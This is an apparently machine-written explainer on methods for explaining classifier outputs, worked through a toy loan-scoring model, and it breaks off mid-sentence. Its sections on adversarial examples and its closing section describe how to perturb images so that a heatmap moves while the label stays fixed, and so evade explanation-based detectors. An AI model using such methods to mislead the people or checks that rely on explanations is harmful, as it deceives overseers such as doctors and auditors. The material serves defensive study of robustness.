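# Explaining Model Outputs for Robustness and Safety: Methods, Failures and Evidence

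## What explanations of model outputs are for

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of machine learning that develops methods for working out why a trained model gave a particular output. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, such a method might list the entries on the form that most influenced the decision. When a model labels a photograph "dog", the method might highlight the most influential pixels. The field goes back at least to the early 1990s, and it grew quickly in the 2010s as companies, hospitals and courts adopted models that nobody could interpret. Much of the interest comes from safety, because a person who can see what a model relied on may notice that it relied on the wrong thing.

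### Scores, gradients and parameters

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Its developers choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than writing the sorting rules themselves. They then run a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the formula's answers mostly match a set of labelled examples. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) set out to explain a network that had learned from 1.2 million photographs to distinguish 1,000 classes.

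For each image, the network computes one number per class, called the class score, and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan and colleagues worked with the scores because the probability of "dog" can rise when another class's score falls, even if the score for "dog" stays the same.

The input gradient is the rate at which a class score changes as each input feature changes slightly. In a photograph the features are the brightness values of the pixels. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is 2. Write $x_0$ for the photograph, $S$ for the score and $w$ for the list of gradients, one per pixel. Then for any image $x$ close to $x_0$,

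$$S(x) \approx S(x_0) + w \cdot (x - x_0).$$

A small change to a pixel moves the score most when the pixel's entry in $w$ is large. Simonyan and colleagues drew the size of these entries as a picture, producing one of the earliest heatmaps (also called saliency maps). A heatmap is a feature attribution laid over an image. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it mattered. The approximation holds only near $x_0$, which causes many problems later.

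A developer who has all of a large model's parameters can recompute an output exactly without knowing why the model produced it. Small models don't need a separate explanation, because their parameters are enough. If a score is a weighted sum of five entries on a form, the five weights are the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes why large models are harder to explain. They have billions or trillions of parameters and represent information across many artificial neurons at once, so researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour.

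### Explaining a model, or building one that people can read

One approach is to leave the model unchanged and compute a post-hoc explanation of its output after training. The other is to restrict the model from the start to a form that a person can follow.

The best-known case for readable models is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that a separate explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Every post-hoc explanation is therefore wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong one time in ten, the reader does not know which time. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors and that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. An algorithm called CORELS produced an alternative model with three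 rules, which predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, black boxes should be prohibited where an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a later survey, puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that such a rule would leave black boxes with few high-stakes uses, if any.

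The argument is strong for tables of meaningful entries, such as age and prior arrests, but weaker for images and text. Rudin grants that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision and that readability is much harder to define there, though she thinks developers can build some of it into vision models without losing accuracy. She also concedes that readable models take more computation and expert time to build. Post-hoc methods remain in use largely because of these difficulties.

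Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output for one input, and a global explanation concerns the whole model. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds from the same network. Their local explanation was a heatmap for a single photograph, and their global one was a synthetic image, generated to maximise the score for a class, that illustrated what the network had learned about that class. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between explaining a model and explaining what it did at a particular moment. In the three-rule list, the whole list is the global explanation and the rule that fired is the local one. A heatmap describes the model's behaviour only around one image, so it does not support conclusions about other images.

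For safety, the most important property of an explanation is faithfulness, meaning that it reflects what the model used to produce its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose developers train a second program on explanations that people wrote, then use it to write a sentence explaining each of the model's decisions. The sentences will sound right because the program was trained to write like a person, but nothing in that training makes them reflect the model's computation. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

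An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be unfaithful. Rudin's example is again COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in such data, so a simple model that uses race can reproduce the scores of a model that does not. An explanation can also contain too little information to explain anything. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Someone shown only the husky map would probably have found it convincing.

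### Two kinds of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. To make "slightly" precise, researchers set a limit, ε (epsilon), on how much any pixel can change. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a common limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the range.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why changes this small can matter so much. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction makes the score worse changes it by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values; with an average weight of 0.01 and ε at 8/255, the score shifts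 by nearly a full point. For a neural network, the attacker picks each pixel's direction using the gradient of the model's error, a calculation closely related to the one behind a gradient heatmap.

Adversarial training is the standard defence. The developer makes adversarial examples during training, gives them the correct labels and trains on them too. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a network that reads handwritten digits, its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error at 86% to 90%, so the benefit came from choosing the worst change rather than just any change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then put the aim in one line:

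$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the error on an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, and $\delta$ for any change within the limit. The inner part finds the change that causes the largest error, and the outer part picks the parameters that keep that error low on average. The method searches for $\delta$ in many small steps instead of one large step. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the trained network still classified 46% of images correctly under a multi-step attack by someone with full access to it.

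Adversarial training aims to improve prediction robustness, which is how well a model keeps its correct output when the input changes. Robustness has improved since 2017, but with some loss of accuracy on untouched images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust of the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models at an ε of 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6% of untouched images and 75.28% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model correctly classifies 99.5% of untouched images.

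Explanation robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. Discussions of "robust explanations" often conflate it with model robustness, but a model can have either one without the other.

Linear models show that a readable model is not necessarily robust. A linear model's input gradient is its list of weights, so this explanation is perfectly faithful and the same for every input. Yet when Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, using ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

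The reverse can happen because the prediction depends on the score's value, while a gradient heatmap depends on its slope. Take a score of $2 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ for a single input $x$. The score always stays within 0.01 of 2, so the prediction is stable, but its slope falls from +10 to −10 as $x$ moves from 0 to about 0.003. A gradient-based explanation would therefore show the feature counting strongly in favour of the class and then, after an invisible change, strongly against it. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou exploited the same kind of difference to alter photographs so that the heatmap changed but the label did not.

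### Five routes from an explanation to a safer system

An explanation can make a system safer only if a person or program acts on it. There are five main ways this could happen, and they require different things of the explanation.

A developer might use explanations to find a flaw before release. Rudin recounts how a group led by Zech noticed that their network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which appears on the image and indicates the type of machine. This is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it, and a model that depends on one can fail at another hospital. Rudin, who criticises post-hoc methods, accepts that an explainable model would have been enough to reveal this shortcut. The developer still has to look at the right images and recognise that the cue is wrong.

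A training procedure might also correct the flaw by penalising the model whenever the explanation puts weight on a region that people have marked as irrelevant. Faithfulness matters more here than when a developer is only looking for clues. If the explanation only loosely reflects how the model works, training can remove the region from the heatmap while the model relies on that region as much as before.

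A detector might use explanations to flag bad inputs while the system is running. If attacked images tend to produce unusual explanations, a program can hold those images back without human review. This works only as long as an attacker cannot manipulate the explanation along with the prediction, so the robustness of explanations matters for security.

An explanation can help a person reject a wrong output. For example, a doctor might overrule a diagnosis after seeing that the model based it on the edge of the scan. This works only if the explanation looks worse when the model is wrong than when it is right. An explanation that always looks sensible could make matters worse by reassuring people who would otherwise have checked the output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls human oversight essential in some safety-critical applications but notes that it is limited by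 automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

Finally, an outsider such as a rejected applicant, an auditor or a court might use an explanation to check a decision, but the organisation under scrutiny usually supplies that explanation. Rudin points out that it is unclear whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an explanation of an automated decision to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

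The experiments and field studies in the following sections test these routes, mostly one or two at a time.

### How official reviews rate the tools

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It defines explainability as methods that attribute a model's behaviour to specific features of its input. It says such methods can help to diagnose errors, which is the developer's use for them, and to settle who is accountable for a failure, which is the outsider's. But it calls the current tools "often unreliable".

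The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 is also skeptical, stating in one heading that nobody can yet reliably explain model outputs. It finds that techniques for explaining a model's internal workings need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. In its survey of safeguards, the report concludes that interpretability and verification tools could support firmer assurances of safety but rarely compete with other methods in practice. It rates adversarial training as effective against attempts at misuse, though gaps persist.

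Both reviews are about general-purpose systems such as chatbots, so their ratings do not carry over directly to a classifier that reads X-rays or scores loans, but they do show where attention has moved. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, describes a shift in 2026 from post-hoc explanations to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make the same shift in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Their section on understanding models covers mechanistic interpretability and psychological study of model behaviour, and has no counterpart to the 2025 paragraph on explainability. However, they write that it is unclear whether mechanistic techniques offer much practical value that simpler methods lack.

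## One loan decision explained by several methods

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on their income, $x_1$, and their savings, $x_2$, both on a scale of the bank's choosing. The model adds the two numbers and caps the total at 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2).$$

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.9. One applicant has an income of 2 and savings of 1. The total is 3, the cap brings the score down to 1, and the bank approves the loan.

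This model is small enough to understand without a post-hoc explanation, which makes it a good test case. Any difference between two explanations must come from the methods, not from something unknown inside the model. Several of the methods need a baseline, which here is (0, 0), an applicant with no income and no savings.

### A score that has hit its cap

For this applicant the input gradient is

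$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\right) = (0, 0).$$

A slightly higher or lower income leaves the total well above 1, so the score doesn't change, and the same is true of savings. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't explain why the bank approved the loan. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) call this problem saturation in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* and illustrate it with a network almost identical to this model. The gradient is attractive because it takes only one forward run of the model and one backward pass, the standard procedure for computing all the gradients at once.

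Two close relatives cost little more to program. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the value of its feature, which here still gives (0, 0). SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients of the $N$ noisy copies, at $N$ times the cost:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_n).$$

With noise of standard deviation 1 on each feature, about 8% of the copies fall below the cap, where both slopes are 1, so SmoothGrad gives roughly (0.08, 0.08). With a standard deviation of 0.5, it gives about (0.002, 0.002).

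Occlusion resets one feature at a time to its baseline and records how far the score drops, without using gradients. Without income the applicant scores $f(0, 1) = 1$, and without savings $f(2, 0) = 1$. Neither removal lowers the score, so the result is (0, 0) again. Either feature alone would have been enough, but a method that removes one at a time cannot detect that.

### Dividing the score between income and savings

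The applicant scores 1 and the baseline scores 0. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, divides that difference among the features. It moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

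On the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the total reaches the cap a third of the way. Both gradients are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each integral is 1/3. The attributions are therefore 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 for income and 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 for savings.

The two shares add up to the whole difference in score, a property called completeness. This property also provides a check on the arithmetic, since a computer has to approximate the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues say the sum takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. With 20 evenly spaced points, the shares for the loan are 0.70 and 0.35. They add up to 1.05, which doesn't match the difference in score, so the developer knows to use more points.

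Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to split the proceeds of a joint venture. The features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in score when it joins. Write $v(S)$ for the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present and the rest sit at the baseline. With $d$ features, the credit for feature $i$, averaged over all orders of joining, is

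$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Income and savings can be added in two orders. In either order, the first one added raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2, which also adds up to 1.

Neither split is a mistake. Integrated gradients raise both features together in proportion, so the larger one contributes more before the score reaches its cap. Shapley values raise one feature all the way and then the other. Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model's score is the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input because it limits the score, while Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers call the preference between the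 two methods "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar and colleagues are more critical of such results, since giving all the credit to the smaller input hides that both matter.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for every subset of features, or $2^d$ scores for $d$ features. That is four scores for the loan and over a million for a model with 20 features. SHAP is the usual name for a family of faster methods. KernelSHAP scores a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the results. It recovers the exact values if every subset is included. TreeSHAP is exact and fast but works only on models built from decision trees.

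Both approaches depend on the baseline. If the bank compares the applicant with someone who has an income of 1 and no savings, that person also scores 1, so there is no difference to divide and both methods give (0, 0). Shapley values also require deciding what it means for a feature to be absent, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe as often the most consequential choice in the method. For example, another model might score applicants on income alone, at a bank where savings always equal half of income. Savings then get no credit if "absent" means replaced by a baseline value, but half the credit if it means unknown, because income can be worked out from savings. Sarpong and Commey report that specialists disagree about which meaning to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend replacement because, they argue, the alternative confuses correlation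 with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that replacement tests the model on combinations of features that never occur.

### Fitting a straight line near the applicant

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, treats the model as a sealed box. It generates random inputs $z$ around the applicant, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to the scores:

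$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - x \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The weight $\pi_x$ makes nearby samples count for more, and $\Omega$ penalises a complicated $g$. The slopes of $g$ are the explanation. (For images and text, LIME usually switches segments or words on and off instead of nudging numbers.)

The score starts to fall where the total drops below 1, and the nearest such point is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ away from the applicant. If every sample stays within that distance, every sample scores 1 and the fitted slopes are (0, 0). If the samples range wider, some score less than 1 and both slopes turn positive. With a large sample from a bell curve around the applicant, equal weights and no penalty, a standard deviation of 1 gives slopes of about 0.08 each, the same as SmoothGrad, and a standard deviation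 of 2 gives about 0.24. So the width of the neighbourhood, which few readers of an explanation ever see, determines whether income appears to matter. Even at the smaller width, 16% of the sampled applicants have negative savings, which is impossible, so the fit relies partly on the model's scores for unrealistic inputs.

Because the samples are random, two runs can also give different explanations. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP across repeated runs. LIME has to run the model once per sample, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that this makes it slower than SHAP variants designed for a particular kind of model, such as TreeSHAP.

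### The nearest applicant the bank would reject

A counterfactual explanation is another input instead of a set of credits. For the approved applicant it solves

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x' - x \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < 0.9.$$

The total has to fall by 2.1, from 3 to 0.9, and the shortest change subtracts 1.05 from each feature, giving (0.95, −0.05). The bank still approves a score of exactly 0.9, so the answer lies just beyond that point.

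Savings cannot be −0.05, so the developer adds a feasibility constraint, a condition that savings cannot be negative. The search then returns (0.9, 0), which is only slightly farther away (1.487 instead of 1.485). Real applications need many such constraints, because the search can otherwise return a nearby but impossible result, such as an applicant whose age has gone down or whose credit history is longer than their life.

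Constraints matter more to someone the bank turned down. An applicant with an income of 0.5 and savings of 0.1 scores 0.6 and needs another 0.3. The nearest approved point is (0.65, 0.25). If the applicant cannot earn more, the useful answer is (0.5, 0.4). If a raise is possible but harder to get than savings, the developer can double changes in income when computing the distance, which gives (0.56, 0.34). *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (Hsieh, Bi and colleagues, 2024) covers this kind of advice separately, as actionable recourse, along with methods that offer several different counterfactuals at once and methods that pick the nearest real person in the data, which at least guarantees that the example is possible.

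The amount of computation needed depends on the search method. At (2, 1), a search that follows gradients has no direction to follow, because the gradient there is zero.

### Tracing a prediction back to the training data

Influence functions concern the examples that shaped the model. They estimate how a prediction would change if the developer removed one training example and trained again, without doing the retraining. Koh and Liang brought the technique from statistics to neural networks in 2017. For a model with parameters $\theta$ and $n$ training examples, removing example $z$ changes the prediction for a query $x$ by approximately

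$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $L(z)$ is the model's error on $z$ and $H$ describes how the average error curves as the parameters change.

The loan formula has no training data, so this example uses a model that predicts the mean of its training numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 10, for every query. Its one parameter is $\theta = 4$. With the error $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the curvature $H$ is 1 and the error gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Dividing this gradient by the curvature and the number of examples gives an estimated change of −6/4 = −1.5 from removing the 10, which would lower the prediction to 2.5. The actual prediction without the 10 is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The estimated change is 25% too small because the method extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change, while removing one of four examples is a large change. With 1,000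 examples, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

For the other three numbers the estimated changes are +0.75, +0.5 and +0.25, so the 10 is the most influential example. This is true for every query, because this model always predicts 4. In a larger model the influence varies with the query through $\nabla_\theta f(x)$, but the factor $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ does not, and it is large for any example the model fits badly. An outlier or a mislabelled example can therefore rank first for many unrelated queries. Such a ranking helps a developer clean data, but it is of little use to an applicant who wants to understand one decision. The method also takes a lot of computation. The number of entries in $H$ is the square of the number of parameters, which is a trillion for a model with a million parameters, so practical versions approximate $H$.

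### Heatmaps from inside an image network

Image classifiers usually contain feature maps, which are grids of numbers that are high wherever some pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from the maps $A^k$ in the last such layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions in each map to get a weight $w_k$, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

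$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heatmap}_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

If two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a position where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A position where their values are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass, but the last layer's grid is coarse, so the heatmap shows blobs when stretched over the photograph. Some developers sharpen it by multiplying it with guided backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that discarding these values can hide the pixels that counted against the class.

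Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it back layer by layer, keeping the total the same. In the basic rule, each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. If one neuron computes the loan score of 1, with income contributing 2 and savings 1, LRP assigns 2/3 to income and 1/3 to savings.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each neuron's value with its value on a reference input, which serves as the baseline. For a neuron whose input changed by $\Delta u$ and output by $\Delta y$, the simplest rule replaces the slope used in an ordinary backward pass with the ratio $\Delta y / \Delta u$. For the loan, the total rose by 3 and the score by 1, so the ratio is 1/3 and the result is again (2/3, 1/3). DeepLIFT needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients need dozens.

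The drawback of that speed is that DeepLIFT may give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function with different wiring. For inputs of zero or more, $\max(0,\, x_1 - 1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0,\, \max(0,\, x_1 - 1) - x_2)$ produce the same output. At the input (3, 1) with a zero reference, DeepLIFT's simplest rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize both DeepLIFT and LRP for this, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the criticism. Sarpong and Commey are more lenient and hold that whether equivalent networks get the same explanation depends on the rules and the architecture.

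### Concepts instead of pixels

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the side of a police van is highlighted, the cause might be the paint, the lettering or the wheel. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people who saw identical feature-based explanations confidently drew contradictory conclusions.

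TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues published in 2018, measures the importance of a concept that a person chooses, such as stripes. The person collects pictures of stripes, and the method finds the direction in one of the network's layers that leads towards those pictures and away from random ones. It then nudges the internal representation of each zebra photograph slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs whose "zebra" score rises, so 45 out of 50 gives 0.9. The size of the rise doesn't count, so a concept that raises every photograph's "zebra" score very slightly gets a TCAV score of 1.

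Someone has to think of a concept such as stripes first, though, and a developer looking for an unexpected flaw does not know which concept to try. Ghorbani and colleagues automated the search for concepts in a method called ACE, which is a global method because it explains a whole class.

1. It takes 50 photographs of the class and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. That makes up to 7,250 segments.
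2. It resizes each segment to the network's normal input size, runs it through the network and records the activity in a late layer.
3. It sorts the segments into 25 clusters by the similarity of that activity and keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster.
4. It discards clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs, such as a patch of grass behind a single van. The remaining clusters are the concepts.
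5. It computes a TCAV score for each concept and ranks them.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 classes of Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier. To test whether the clusters were coherent, they asked 30 people to pick the odd one out of six images. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. In another test, participants judged four segments of one concept more meaningful than four random segments 95.6% of the time. When they described the concept in one word, about 56% used the most common word or a synonym.

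These tests show that people recognise the clusters. Two further experiments tested whether the network depends on them. On 1,000 new photographs, the five highest-ranked concepts alone were enough to recover about 80% of the network's original accuracy, and removing them made it misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had previously got right. The researchers also scattered segments of a class's four top concepts at random over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still named the right class more than 80% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes, so for some classes it doesn't need the concepts to be in their usual arrangement. However, pictures with holes or loose patches look nothing like the training data, so some of the errors after removal may come from the strangeness of the images rather than the loss of the concepts.

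The most useful result for safety concerns basketball, where ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the top concept, ahead of the ball. The group then checked 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them, which suggests that ACE had found a likely shortcut without anyone asking about it.

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in ACE. It sometimes returns incoherent clusters, though never among the top five concepts of a class. It also splits what looks like one concept into several; for example, it treated wavy, calm and shiny sea as separate concepts. And it can only find concepts that correspond to a patch of pixels, so it can't find one like "more people than chairs". ACE's results also depend on its settings, and *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a visual tool built on ACE, defaults to 10 clusters and an earlier layer of the network.

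### Why the methods disagree, and how often

| Method | Result for the loan | What it computes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (0, 0) | Effect of a tiny change | One backward pass |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | Effect of removing one feature | One run per feature |
| Integrated gradients | (2/3, 1/3) | Share of the rise from the baseline, with features rising together | 20 to 300 backward passes |
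| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | Average share over all orders of joining | $2^d$ runs if exact |
| LIME | (0, 0) or positive slopes | Best straight-line fit within a chosen distance | One run per sample |
| Counterfactual | (0.9, 0) | Nearest possible applicant at the edge of rejection | Depends on the search |

Every result in the table is correct. The results differ because each method is designed to answer a different question. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, makes a similar point about explanations that list the smallest set of features sufficient for the decision. The loan has two such sets, income alone and savings alone, and the model gives no reason to prefer either. A better algorithm will not remove these differences. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes a 2022 proof by Han and colleagues that no single attribution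 method can approximate every model faithfully.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much this matters on real models. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed, meaning that they put different features at the top, ranked features differently or gave them opposite signs. The interviewees did not count differences in the numbers alone, which nearly all of them expected. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

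Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tabular data, news text and photographs. For a neural network trained on the seven features of the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Pairs agreed more on which features were in the top five, but any two lists of five out of seven features must share at least three. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large segments, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

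Much of this follows a pattern that the loan model can reproduce. On the tables, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. For a loan applicant at (0.4, 0.2), well below the cap, the gradient is (1, 1), and SmoothGrad with a little noise gives the same. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give (0.4, 0.2). The gradient and SmoothGrad measure the effect per unit of a feature, while the other three methods measure the effect of the amount the applicant has. Sarpong and Commey therefore advise checking that two methods share the same output, features, baseline and notion of absence, and that both have run for long enough, before treating a disagreement as a finding about the model.

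Practitioners seldom do this. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations, the participants mostly chose based on the method's reputation, their own intuition, or a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. They picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7% of those that involved it. The paper's best-known figure, that 86% of practitioners settle disagreements by arbitrary rules or don't know how to settle them, comes from only 14 people.

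Later work on lending data found milder disagreement. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, though with only 17 inputs chance alone would give about six. The order of the features matched only weakly (a correlation of 0.43, too low to rule out chance with so few features). Preparing the data differently can also change an explanation. When Patel replaced exact ages with age bands, at most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed, but for 45% to 94% of people the SHAP value changed substantially while the class stayed the same. The ranking of the features hardly changed, so it would be safer to rely on the ranking than on the SHAP values.

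Several methods can agree on a misleading explanation. For the loan, the gradient, gradient × input, occlusion and a narrow LIME fit all give (0, 0), so a bank that took a vote among them would conclude that neither income nor savings affected the approval. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool that displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side, treats agreement as a practical sign of robustness. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods fail in different ways. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different methods agree about them, which removes the conflict but does not by itself make the shared explanation faithful.

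Explanations also vary when the same method is applied to different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made equivalent predictions on 20 datasets, and 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both models rated high-risk, the main factor was typically prior convictions in a tree-based model and age in a linear one. Even with a flawless method, a defendant's explanation would depend on which of two equally good models the court used.

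## Changing the heatmap without changing the prediction

An explanation can change sharply when the input changes invisibly, even if the method and the model stay fixed. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed how to cause this deliberately in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017 preprint, published at AAAI in 2019). They altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, which moved the heatmap to another part of the picture without changing the network's label.

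One of their concerns is medical use. Suppose a network labels a tissue image as malignant and a doctor uses the heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. Altering the image could send the doctor to the wrong spot without changing the label, so checking the label would not reveal the problem.

### Searching for an image with a different heatmap

Write $I(x)$ for the explanation of an image $x$, after taking absolute values and scaling them to add up to 1. Because of the scaling, an attacker gains nothing by making the whole heatmap stronger or weaker and has to shift importance from some pixels to others. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

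$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x).$$

$D$ measures how much the explanation changes, and $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues used a different $D$ for each of three attacks. The top-k attack lowers the total importance of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre attack moves the heatmap's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by importance, as far as possible. The targeted attack raises the total importance inside a region the attacker chooses.

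The search resembles a multi-step attack on a prediction. In each round, it computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel by 0.5 in the direction that increases $D$, and limits each pixel's total change to ε. After 300 rounds, it returns the image with the largest $D$ among those that kept the original label.

There is one obstacle. Most image networks of the time used ReLU units, which output $\max(0, u)$ for an input $u$. The slope of such a unit is either 0 or 1, so the gradient of the whole network stays constant over small regions and then jumps. Within a region, a tiny change to the image leaves a gradient heatmap exactly as it was, so the search has no direction to follow. The researchers therefore replaced ReLU during the search with softplus,

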